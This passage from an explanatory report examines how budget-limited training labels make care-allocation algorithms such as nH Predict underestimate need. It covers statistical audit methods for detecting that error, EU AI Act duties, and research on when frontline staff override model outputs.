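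Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often than that. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers or reviewers therefore reversed about a tenth of all denials, but the figures don't show how many of the rest were wrong. They cover every kind of care, not just nursing facilities, and exclude decisions to end a stay that has already begun.

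A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's quality rating would suffer if the reviewer disagreed. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed.

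The plaintiffs' experience doesn't fit a 90% success rate. Independent reviewers ruled against Clemens and Perry more than once. They sided with Glennette Kell in September 2023, then decided two weeks later that she no longer needed the facility. But people who lost their appeals have more reason to sue, so these cases are no more representative than the successful appeals.

A denial also may not follow the tool's prediction, since an insurer can refuse to pay before the predicted date or because of missing paperwork. Nobody appeals a stay that the insurer funded for too long, so appeals cannot show how often the tool predicts too many days. If true, the 90% figure would show that many denials are overturned on appeal, but not that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time.

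The health department's inspector general used a better method in an April 2022 report, because it didn't depend on who chose to appeal. Reviewers examined a random sample of prior authorisation denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. But the sample came from one week in June 2019, just before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of UnitedHealthcare's use of the tool.

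### What the court has left to decide

The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract and the duty to carry it out in good faith. The main question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

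The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that software had taken the physicians' place, without proving that anyone's stay was too short. One of their measures of damages is what members overpaid in premiums, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). The court could calculate that amount without working out how many days of care anybody needed.

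In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The court also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later steps.

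### Federal rules and the next set of labels

A federal rule that took effect in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators issued guidance saying that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

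This protects patients from an insurer that applies a prediction automatically, but it does not correct the label the prediction is trained on. An insurer could follow the rule in every case and still plan discharges and schedule reviews with a tool whose estimates are five days too short.

Traditional Medicare is expanding its use of prior authorisation. Its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, pays technology companies to review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. The companies receive a share of the spending their reviews avert. The pilot does not cover nursing facility stays, but its decisions could become training labels for later models, which would reproduce any refusals the payment arrangement had encouraged. Medicare could test whether the arrangement encourages refusals by giving a sample of the same requests to reviewers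 paid a fixed fee.

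## How one-sided error is detected

Tests on held-out cases miss under-provision bias because they compare predictions with labels, not with need. With f(X) as the prediction, Y as the label and N as need,

average of [f(X) − N] = average of [f(X) − Y] + average of [Y − N]

The usual test measures only the first term on the right, which fitting the model has already brought close to zero. Past budget limits affect the second term, the gap between label and need. For type B in the earlier example, the first term is zero and the second is −7.5 hours.

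Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers who study how people and models make decisions together typically judge both by their accuracy against the labels in a dataset. By that standard, a nurse who correctly says that a patient needs more than the old limit allowed counts as inaccurate.

To detect the error, an auditor needs either evidence from outside the labels or signs within them that a budget limited the decisions. Nearly all the tests below work equally well for regressions, rule sets and machine learning, because they don't depend on how the model calculates its output.

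### Signed error against an independent measure

If the agency has a measure of need that its budget did not affect, the auditor can subtract it from each prediction and average the differences, keeping the minus signs. Many accuracy statistics drop the signs, so an average error of 5 hours could mean that the errors go both ways or that every prediction is too low.

Detecting one-sided error takes more than one average for the whole population. Suppose a council has an independent measure of need for residents of its towns and the surrounding countryside.

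| Predicted hours a week | Share of people | Average signed error, towns | Average signed error, countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 50% | +1 | +1 |
| 10 to 20 | 30% | −1 | −1 |
| Over 20 | 20% | −8 | −8 |

A fifth of the people are 8 hours short, even though the overall average error, −1.4 hours, looks small. An auditor who checked only for differences between towns and countryside would find none in any row and might call the model fair.

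The auditor should group people by predicted need, as in the table, not by measured need. Suppose a model correctly predicts the type B average of 30 hours. Its prediction will be 10 hours too low for those who turn out to need 40 and 10 hours too high for those who need 20. An auditor who looked only at the neediest people would report a 10-hour shortfall in a model with no bias.

When the measure and the prediction are in the same units, such as hours, subtracting one from the other reveals level error. The 2019 comparison of Black and White patients set a count of illnesses against a prediction in dollars, so it could reveal ranking error but not how much care either group lacked.

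Random mistakes in the measure average out. The test fails if the measure has the same limits as the label, because the model will then appear to have no error. This may happen with a count of diagnoses where people can't get appointments.

### Blind reassessment of a random sample

Most agencies have no independent measure of need and would have to create one. They could draw a random sample of everyone who applied, including people they refused, and have clinicians who had no part in the original decisions assess them. The clinicians would estimate how many hours of care each person needs to reach a stated standard, without seeing the model's score, the person's current package, the price of care or the state of the budget.

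The number of people to reassess depends on how much the predictions and reassessments differ from person to person:

n = (1.96 × s ÷ m)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and m is the margin of error the agency will accept at 95% confidence. If s is 12 hours in a small pilot and the agency wants to estimate the average error to within 2 hours, it needs a sample of 139 people.

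That sample would still miss a true shortfall of 2 hours about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to come out below 2 as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, the agency needs a larger sample:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 12 ÷ 2)² ≈ 283

An equally reliable answer for each of five score bands requires 283 people per band, or 1,415 altogether. If every interview took three hours, as the most complex ones do in Australia, the fieldwork would take 4,245 hours, or about two and a half years of one assessor's time. That is a small amount of work for a programme that carries out 200,000 assessments a year.

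Clinicians will notice things the model has no data on, such as a steep staircase or an exhausted husband. This increases s, and therefore the sample size needed, but does not bias the average.

Clinicians' habits are a greater threat, because years of working under a tight limit may lower their estimates even when nobody mentions money. They may also recommend too much when they have no budget in view, as some of the Irish professionals admitted doing. An agency could measure how much knowing the budget influences clinicians by telling a randomly chosen half of them what it is and comparing the two groups' estimates. The comparison would not show which group's estimates are closer to actual need.

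Several practical problems can also distort the result:

- Existing care hides need. A man whose carer washes him every morning will look as if he manages well.
- Blinding is imperfect, because people talk about the care they already get.
- If the frailest people decline a second visit, the sample will understate need.
- If the clinicians come six months later, some people will have got worse, and the auditor may mistake their decline for an error in the original prediction.

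### Labels that rise with supply

An auditor who can't measure need can still check whether money or capacity affected the labels. The method is to compare similar people whose labels date from times or places with different supply. In a regression, this means adding supply to the person's features:

label = a + b × features + c × supply

If c is clearly above zero, people with the same recorded needs got higher labels when more was available. For example, a council might find that applicants with the same assessment scores got 14 hours in April, when its financial year began, and 11 in February, when the money was running out.

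The comparison is fair only if need did not change along with supply. In winter, hospital beds fill up, but people are also sicker, and families may move closer to a care home because a parent is getting worse. Supply that varies by chance gives the best comparison. The British study of critical care beds was persuasive because patients were equally ill on average whether or not a bed was free.

The test usually detects only part of the shortfall. In the earlier example, raising the cap from 25 hours to 35 lifts type B's average label by 5 hours, although the original labels were 7.5 hours too low. If the cap is the same in every area and never changes, the labels do not vary with supply, and the auditor finds nothing however large the shortfall is.

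A positive result may mean that the February packages were too small, or that the April ones were too large because the council had money to spend. The value of c can also be negative. For example, nurses in an American emergency department assigned more urgent triage levels when it was crowded. The auditor should therefore look for effects in both directions.

### Harm after low allocations

When people get too little care, some of them come to harm that adequate care would have prevented, such as pressure sores or a fall while trying to wash alone. But people with small care packages can't simply be compared with people with large ones, who are usually sicker and come to more harm whatever care they receive. Guerdan and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty, which is that the data contain the outcome of the actual decision but not what would have happened under a different one.

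A cut-off in the score can help reveal underestimated need. Suppose people who score below 50 get 10 hours of care a week and everyone else gets 16. People who score 49 and 50 are almost alike but get different amounts of care. If 120 of 1,000 people just below the line enter hospital within a year, compared with 80 of 1,000 just above it, the extra 6 hours prevented about 40 admissions per 1,000 people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. If the agency's standard includes avoiding preventable admissions, 10 hours was too little for at least some of the people who got it.

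The result applies only to people near the cut-off and doesn't show how many more hours they needed. It is also unreliable if assessors know the cut-off and adjust their answers to lift clients over it. An auditor can check for this by counting how many clients got each score. A shortage of 49s next to a surplus of 50s suggests that somebody has been adjusting the scores.

Finding no extra harm is weak evidence that care was sufficient. A daughter may have given up her job to provide the missing care, or a full hospital may have turned people away. If the standard for sufficient care includes leaving the house once a week, databases are unlikely to record who stayed indoors.

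### Labels that pile up at a ceiling

A ceiling on spending often appears as a spike in a chart of the labels. Suppose a council has 5,000 care packages and a ceiling of £26,000 a year. Each £1,000 band from £20,000 to £25,000 contains about 50 packages, the band that ends at the ceiling contains 400, and no package exceeds it. Without a ceiling, one would expect about 50 in that last band, so around 350 people, or 7% of the total, probably needed more than £26,000.

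The pile-up provides an estimate of how many people needed more than the cap, but not how much more. If the 350 people needed an average of £5,000 more, the labels are too low by an average of £350 across the population. If they needed an average of £15,000 more, the labels are too low by an average of £1,050. The auditor could reassess a sample of the 350 to find out which figure is closer.

Labels can cluster at certain values for reasons other than a limit, such as staff rounding to whole hours or a programme offering only four sizes of package. A comparison group not subject to the limit, such as nursing-facility patients whose extra insurance covers the daily fee, helps to distinguish these causes from the effect of the limit.

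Many budget limits don't cause packages to pile up at a ceiling. If a council cuts every package by a fifth, the chart keeps its shape and shifts to the left. Cuts spread over the whole range when a funding panel decides case by case, or when social workers ask for less than the ceiling to avoid an argument.

### Who recorded the labels, and under what limits

A documentary audit traces a label back to the person who first wrote it down. It needs no statistics and may take only a few weeks. For each label, the auditor would ask:

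- Who entered the value, and what did they know about the budget at the time?
- Did a manager, funding panel or computer program change it later, and does the earlier value survive?
- Which caps, eligibility thresholds, price lists and waiting lists applied that year?
- Which records did the developer discard, and why?
- Did anyone scale the results to fit the money available?

Saved drafts are especially useful. If an assessor first entered 20 hours and the panel reduced it to 10, the auditor has both an estimate of need and the size of the cut. With fifty such files, the auditor could also tell whether panels cut large packages more than small ones, which would distort the model's ranking of cases as well as the level of need it predicts.

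Documents can show that a limit existed and whom it applied to. In West Virginia, they showed when officials had tightened approvals. But some limits are never written down. If a team leader tells new staff that nobody gets more than 15 hours, and they never ask for more, even their first drafts will be too low. Interviews with former staff may reveal some of these limits. Sometimes, as in Arkansas, the agency has lost the data, and the auditor has to rely on other tests.

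### Bounds from appeals

Agencies that have never tested their model against need usually know how many people appealed. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions about hours of care. People appeal 300 of them, and reviewers reverse 180. The reversal rate is 60%, but the share of all decisions that were wrong is

(180 + wrong decisions among the 9,700 that nobody appealed) ÷ 10,000

If every reversal marks an error, the 120 decisions the reviewers upheld were right, and nothing is known about the other 9,700, then the share of wrong decisions lies between 1.8% and 98.8%. The lower figure applies if none of the 9,700 were wrong, and the upper figure applies if all of them were.

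A further assumption, that unappealed decisions are wrong no more often than appealed ones, narrows the range. At most 60% of unappealed decisions are then wrong, so the overall maximum is also 60%. The assumption is reasonable where people appeal because they have a strong case, but not where those with the worst decisions are too ill to appeal.

Reviewing a random sample of unappealed cases helps much more. Suppose reviewers examine 400 of them and find 60 wrong, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unappealed decisions is 11.5% to 18.5%. Adding the 180 reversals gives a best estimate of 16.4% for all decisions.

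| Evidence | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 1.8% | 98.8% |
| Appeals, if unappealed decisions are wrong no more often | 1.8% | 60.0% |
| Appeals and 100 random unappealed cases, 15 of them wrong | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Appeals and 400 random unappealed cases, 60 of them wrong | 13.0% | 19.7% |

The last two rows are 95% confidence intervals, not absolute limits. Even 100 files narrow the range from 97 percentage points to less than 14.

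Mistakes by the people who decide appeals matter little here because appeals make up only 3% of the decisions. The standard that reviewers use for the random sample matters far more. If they only check whether staff applied the formula correctly, they will find typing errors but miss every case in which the formula itself gives too little. The Australian reviews may have this problem, and they also cover a very small share of applicants.

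Reviewers of the random sample should record the direction and size of each error, because a wrong decision can be too low or too high. If 45 of the 60 wrong decisions were too low and 15 too high, the agency could estimate that 12.7% of all its decisions gave too little and 3.6% gave too much. It would also need the number of hours in each case to calculate the average error.

### Published audit guidance

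The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2021 for health organisations, starts with a list of the algorithms an organisation uses. For each one, staff write down what it should predict and what it actually predicts, then check whether the two diverge for disadvantaged groups. If they do, the organisation should retrain the algorithm or stop using it. Writing down both targets would reveal an algorithm that predicts something like spending instead of need, but comparing groups would not detect a shortage that affected everyone equally.

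Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of three measures that a developer can calculate from the training data alone. They present it as a proof of concept for machine-learning classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "qualifies" and "does not qualify".

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
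- Separation difference compares how well a model trained on the data separates people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones, within each group and between the groups. Biased labels should make the disadvantaged group harder to separate, which gives a high value.
- Proxy strength is how well the other features reveal which group a person belongs to, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays but only 0.68 for ethnicity in employment data.

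Ceccon's team tested the measures by adding each kind of bias to existing datasets, and each measure responded mainly to the bias it was meant to detect. The measures are easy to apply because they need no outside data. But they have the same limitation as the playbook's check, because two of them compare groups directly and the third indicates only how easily a model could tell the groups apart.

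Separation difference can also mislead when a limit is applied consistently. In Ceccon's tests, similar people can end up with different altered labels, whereas a budget rule may be perfectly consistent. Suppose a council grants a large package to anyone in the advantaged group who needs at least 20 hours, but to people in the disadvantaged group only if they need at least 30. A model that ranks everyone by need separates the labels perfectly within each group.

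Every disadvantaged person with a large package ranks above every advantaged person without one. But some advantaged people with a large package rank below disadvantaged people without one, for example when the advantaged person needs 22 hours and the disadvantaged person needs 28. Separation difference is then negative, as if the labels were biased against the advantaged group. A low value therefore does not prove that the labels are sound.

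### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this checking a legal duty by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data and correct them. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

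| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for emergency patient triage or for deciding who gets public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are high-risk as part of regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly |

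A private hospital could therefore keep using a triage model it installed in 2027 without ever meeting the new requirements, if the design stays the same. The regulation does not settle whether refitting a model to newer records counts as a significant change, a question that will matter a great deal for allocation models.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of systems it considers high-risk, including software that distributes limited home-care hours among eligible people, assesses eligibility for social benefits, or prioritises patients in emergency departments. A triage tool remains high-risk even if a clinician checks its output, according to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke of the draft guidelines the Commission issued in May. A triage tool that is also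 a medical device may have to meet both the high-risk and the medical-device rules.

Some tools that can cause the same harm fall outside these examples. The European Commission does not treat software that manages health insurance claims as high-risk under the Act's insurance category, so a European insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying might not be subject to the duty. The Commission also exempts software that only summarises medical reports for an official who decides on benefits, because the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. If the official relies on the summary instead, an omission like those in Gemma's summaries of women's case notes could affect the decision. A model that only sets ward staffing does not decide any individual's eligibility or place in a queue, so it probably falls outside both categories.

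It is less clear how the Act applies to rule sets. Its list of AI technologies includes expert systems, so a tool that uses rules can still fall under the Act, although a simple points questionnaire may not count as AI at all. When developers build a high-risk system without training a model, the data requirements apply only to the data used for testing. If designers chose a rule set's cut-offs by hand to match past care packages, the law might not require anyone to examine those packages.

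The duty is broader than most fairness audits because it covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety or their fundamental rights, as well as biases that lead to illegal discrimination. A model that allocates too little care to everyone could easily endanger health without discriminating against anyone, so a provider that only compared groups would arguably not have met the duty. The Act also specifically addresses cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when a council refits a model to packages that the model limited.

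The 2026 regulation makes it easier to check for errors by group. Organisations that use a high-risk system, as well as those that supply it, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so an agency may have to collect it again to repeat the audit. The regulation does not require these organisations to run such checks.

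No official standard yet explains how to test for bias. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider preparing for December 2027 will have to choose its own tests.

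### Choosing a test

An agency with little money could begin by reading the documents and charting its labels, which it already has. If either suggests a limit, a blind reassessment is the best way to measure the shortfall, because the other tests mainly show that one exists. In the table, level error is error in how much need the model predicts, and ranking error is error in which people it ranks as needier than others.

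| Test | Data needed | Error it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | Past labels held back from fitting | Neither, if a budget affected the labels |
| Signed error | A measure of need that the budget did not affect | Both if the measure is in the same units as the prediction, otherwise ranking only |
| Blind reassessment | A random sample of all applicants; clinicians who see neither score nor budget | Both |
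| Variation in supply | Labels with dates or places; records of beds, staff or money | Level, usually only part of it; ranking if some types of people lose more than others |
| Harm after low allocations | Later outcomes for similar people on either side of a cut-off | Level, near the cut-off and without its size |
| Pile-up at a ceiling | All the labels and the value of the cap | Level, as the number of people affected |
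| Documentary audit | Rules, saved drafts, panel decisions and staff interviews | Both if drafts survive, otherwise only grounds for suspicion |
| Appeals with a random review | Appeal outcomes; a random sample of unappealed cases | Level if reviewers judge need and record hours; ranking if they also compare types of people |
| Data bias profile | Training data that includes each person's group | Some ranking error between groups |

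## What frontline overrides reveal

An agency that has never paid for a blind reassessment may still have records of when a nurse, social worker or call screener overrode its model. If staff keep raising the model's figures, the figures may well be too low. The strength of this evidence depends on why staff raise them and what stops them from doing so more often.

### Four ways from 10 hours to 14

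An override occurs when a worker decides to depart from a model's output and that decision is recorded. The worker must have the authority to decide otherwise, and the record must keep both the model's output and the worker's decision. For example, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a machine-learning tool that shows nurses in American emergency departments a recommended urgency level and lets them assign a different one. A nurse who enters level 2 when the tool recommends level 3 has overridden it.

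Other events can lead to the same final number of hours. Suppose a model allocates 10 hours of help a week to the woman who lives alone after a stroke, and she ends up with 14.

| Event | What happens | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The assessor leaves her answers alone and awards 14 hours | 10 from the model, 14 from the assessor |
| Appeal | She objects, and a reviewer awards 14 hours | 10, then 14 |
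| Data correction | The form wrongly says she can climb stairs; the assessor fixes it and the model now gives 14 | 14, and perhaps the old answer |
| Changed input | The assessor records that she can't wash her face, which she can, because the model then gives 14 | 14 and a false answer |

The woman, rather than a worker, starts an appeal. A data correction shows that an input was wrong, but the assessor still accepts the model's output for the corrected input. The assessor who enters the false answer may well think 10 hours is too few, but nobody could tell that from the database. Australia's rule that assessors may change answers but not funding levels encourages false answers like this one.

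### When nobody overrides the model

A missing override does not show that the worker agreed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three clinicians whose software recommends starting the same heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another newcomer accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. The record shows two acceptances and one override, but only the experienced doctor judged whether the drug suited the patient.

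A decision that happens to match a model's score can look like agreement in the records even if the worker never saw the score or ignored it. In the child-protection trial reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that teams consulted a voluntary risk score in at least 73% of decisions, so they may not have seen it in up to 27%. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports of maltreatment. Teams that had the score paid attention to very high and very low values and discounted those in the middle.

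An assessor may also leave 10 hours unchanged because the agency has no more carers to send.

Frequent overrides don't prove that a model is bad either. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Many people attribute such rates to staff seeing too many alerts.

### The argument in four premises

Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, argue that overrides are valuable because an expert has made a real decision about a real patient. Their paper sets out a framework and reports no results. To use overrides as evidence of underestimated need, one would have to assume that:

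1. workers see relevant facts that the model lacks;
2. they act on those facts when the model understates need;
3. the budget that lowered the model's labels has not also shaped their judgement; and
4. they can depart from the model, on the record, without penalty.

If all of this were true, frontline staff would raise the allocations of a model that under-provides more often or by larger amounts than they lowered them, and the size of the increases would indicate how much need the model was missing.

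### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that workers notice a model's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county uses a statistical model to help call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model uses county records to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report, and gives a score from 1 to 20. After the launch in August 2016, a glitch fed the model some wrong values, often zeros where there should have been a history, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high.

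In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores shown to screeners with the scores the model should have produced, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among those investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals and 15% of the rest. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

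These screeners clearly saw and acted on facts that the score had missed, but the errors they caught were in the inputs. They could look up the family history behind the incorrect inputs, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. A model trained on capped care packages can underestimate need even when its inputs are correct, and checking the inputs would not reveal this. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged screeners against the correctly calculated score, which would itself be too low if the labels used to train the model were too low.

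Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county by analysing its records, watching screeners work and interviewing them. If screeners had followed the score automatically, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The actual difference was 9 points. Screeners narrowed the gap by considering everything they knew about a referral and allowing for the tool's limitations.

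The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the work.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Decisions counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the score automatically | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 48.4% |
| Screeners using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 50.4% |

The finding about the gap still holds, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the original data, the score alone had been right more often, by 51.0% to 46.5%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they doubt that the model's targets are a fair test of screeners with different goals.

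One group may need more investigations than the other, so a narrower racial gap does not show that screeners measured need better. On balance, screeners also overrode the score downward, investigating fewer children of both races than they would have by following it alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in screening and in removals from home. This is compatible with the finding by Cheng's team, because Rittenhouse's team compared screeners who had the tool with screeners before it was introduced, while Cheng's team compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone.

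### Better choices, the same number of visits

Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence because they assigned the tool at random and used hospital records to measure harm to children. In their trial (N = 4,681), teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, with or without the tool's score, which predicted removal to foster care within two years. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

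The teams achieved this without simply following the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their meeting notes suggest that the score led them to focus on things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Testing the algorithm without workers was neither legal nor practical, but Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

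The overrides also suggest that workers may have been considering whether another investigation would help, whereas the score estimates how much danger a child is in. A worker who decided not to visit a high-scoring child may therefore not have disputed the predicted danger. Similarly, in care, a physiotherapist might agree that a man is very frail but think that more therapy would not help him.

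Neither agency investigated noticeably more families once it had the tool. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate stayed around 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the agency investigating as many cases as its resources allow. When the number of investigations is fixed, each upward override requires a downward one.

Suppose investigators can visit 45 of 100 families, but 60 need a visit. The model picks 45, and screeners swap ten of them for ten others. The log then shows ten upward and ten downward overrides, as if the model erred equally in both directions, even though at least 15 families who need a visit don't get one. The swaps may show that the model ranked some families wrongly, but not that it underestimates how many need a visit.

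### Judges and managers who did worse

Outside child protection, people who override a score often do worse than if they had followed it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points-based tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

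Comparing judges with the tool is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate how all defendants below that score would have behaved. They then calculated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the same share of people as each judge did.

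Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, such as mental illness or drug use. The weaker judges seem to have overreacted to vivid events, detaining more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release.

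Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The sample after testing began includes about 91,000 hires and 445 managers. A manager made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job, for example a yellow over a green. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6% less time.

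Some of these exceptions were probably not overrides. The data do not include job offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant because a green applicant turned the job down. The result still held among pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this explanation is less likely.

These findings apply only partly to care. Judges in the bail study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. A home-care assessor may spend hours with someone and see signs of need such as unwashed dishes. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that private impressions may be more useful in complex jobs.

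The training labels also differ. Courts record whether a released defendant returns to court, and budgets don't determine that outcome. A person who overrides a model trained on those records is more likely to be wrong than one who overrides a model trained on rationed care.

Angelova and colleagues also hold the release rate fixed, to separate a judge's skill from a preference for leniency. A judge who thought the tool too strict with everyone, but agreed with its ranking, would score exactly as well as the tool. The method therefore tests whether people rank cases better than a model, but it cannot show whether they are right that all its scores are too low.

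The warning that an override can be a mistake does carry over. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* found that, in the hospital where nurses under-triaged many of the sicker children, the nurses matched the doctor's urgency level in 53.1% of cases and ChatGPT 4o matched it in 76.1%. Likewise, a social worker whose last client died after a fall may award extra hours to the next few people, whether or not they need them.

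### Staff who ration

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and social workers in effect make policy, because they decide how general rules apply to each person. They rarely have the time or money to meet demand, so they ration. They make people wait, favour cases likely to go well, and over time lower their expectations of what the job can achieve.

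The Norwegian officials who fitted older people's needs to low-cost services were rationing in this sense, and so were the English social workers who trimmed requests before a funding panel saw them. Such workers may override a model and still request far less than a person needs. If the woman who had a stroke needs 20 hours and the model gives 10, an assessor who knows that the panel rejects anything above 12 may write 12. That override reveals only 2 of the 10 missing hours.

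Staff will often not override a model trained on packages they approved under the same budget, because its figure of 10 hours will look normal to them. The Irish professionals who chose smaller packages once they saw a budget would have had few objections to a model fitted to those packages. The third premise is therefore weakest in places with a long history of under-provision.

Direct evidence that scarce resources affect how staff use scores is more limited, and some of it comes from the courts. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly because they had to handle heavy caseloads with few resources.

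Nurses on an American health phone line used a deliberately cautious set of rules to tell callers how soon to seek help, and could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,196 of these consultations in *A Prospective, Observational Study*. The physicians lowered the urgency in 34% of them and raised it in 10%.

This suggests that the rules were overly cautious, but nurses chose which calls to refer and were encouraged to refer the urgent ones, where there was more room to lower the urgency than to raise it. Opening hours also affected the advice. If the rules recommended that a caller be seen within four hours but the clinic was about to close, the physician had to either send the caller to an emergency department or let them wait longer. Two callers with the same symptoms could therefore receive opposite overrides, one upward and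 one downward, because the clinic was closed.

How a clinic is paid can also affect which way its doctors override the model. Singh and colleagues point out that a clinic paid for each visit has reason to refer the heart-failure patient to a cardiologist, while one paid for results has reason to start the drug itself. In either clinic, the override may look like a medical judgement.

### The cost of disagreeing

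Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. When a model underestimates need, the important form of this bias is what De-Arteaga and colleagues call an error of omission, in which a worker overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. They cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on such systems too much. Triage nurses work under this kind of time pressure. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study in China, says that they have three to five minutes per patient, and found that they were vague about their own responsibilities when AI was involved.

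People may also follow a model because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake did less harm to judges who could point to the recommendation. Similarly, an assessor who accepts a recommended 10 hours can point to the model, but would have to justify the extra spending if they awarded 16.

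Child-protection workers deferred much less. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Workers dismissed scores they disagreed with, saying that the model put too much weight on a family's history and did not account for context. But these teams were new to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start work after such a tool is introduced would question it as readily as those who learned the job without it. If not, overrides will become rarer over time even if the model does not improve.

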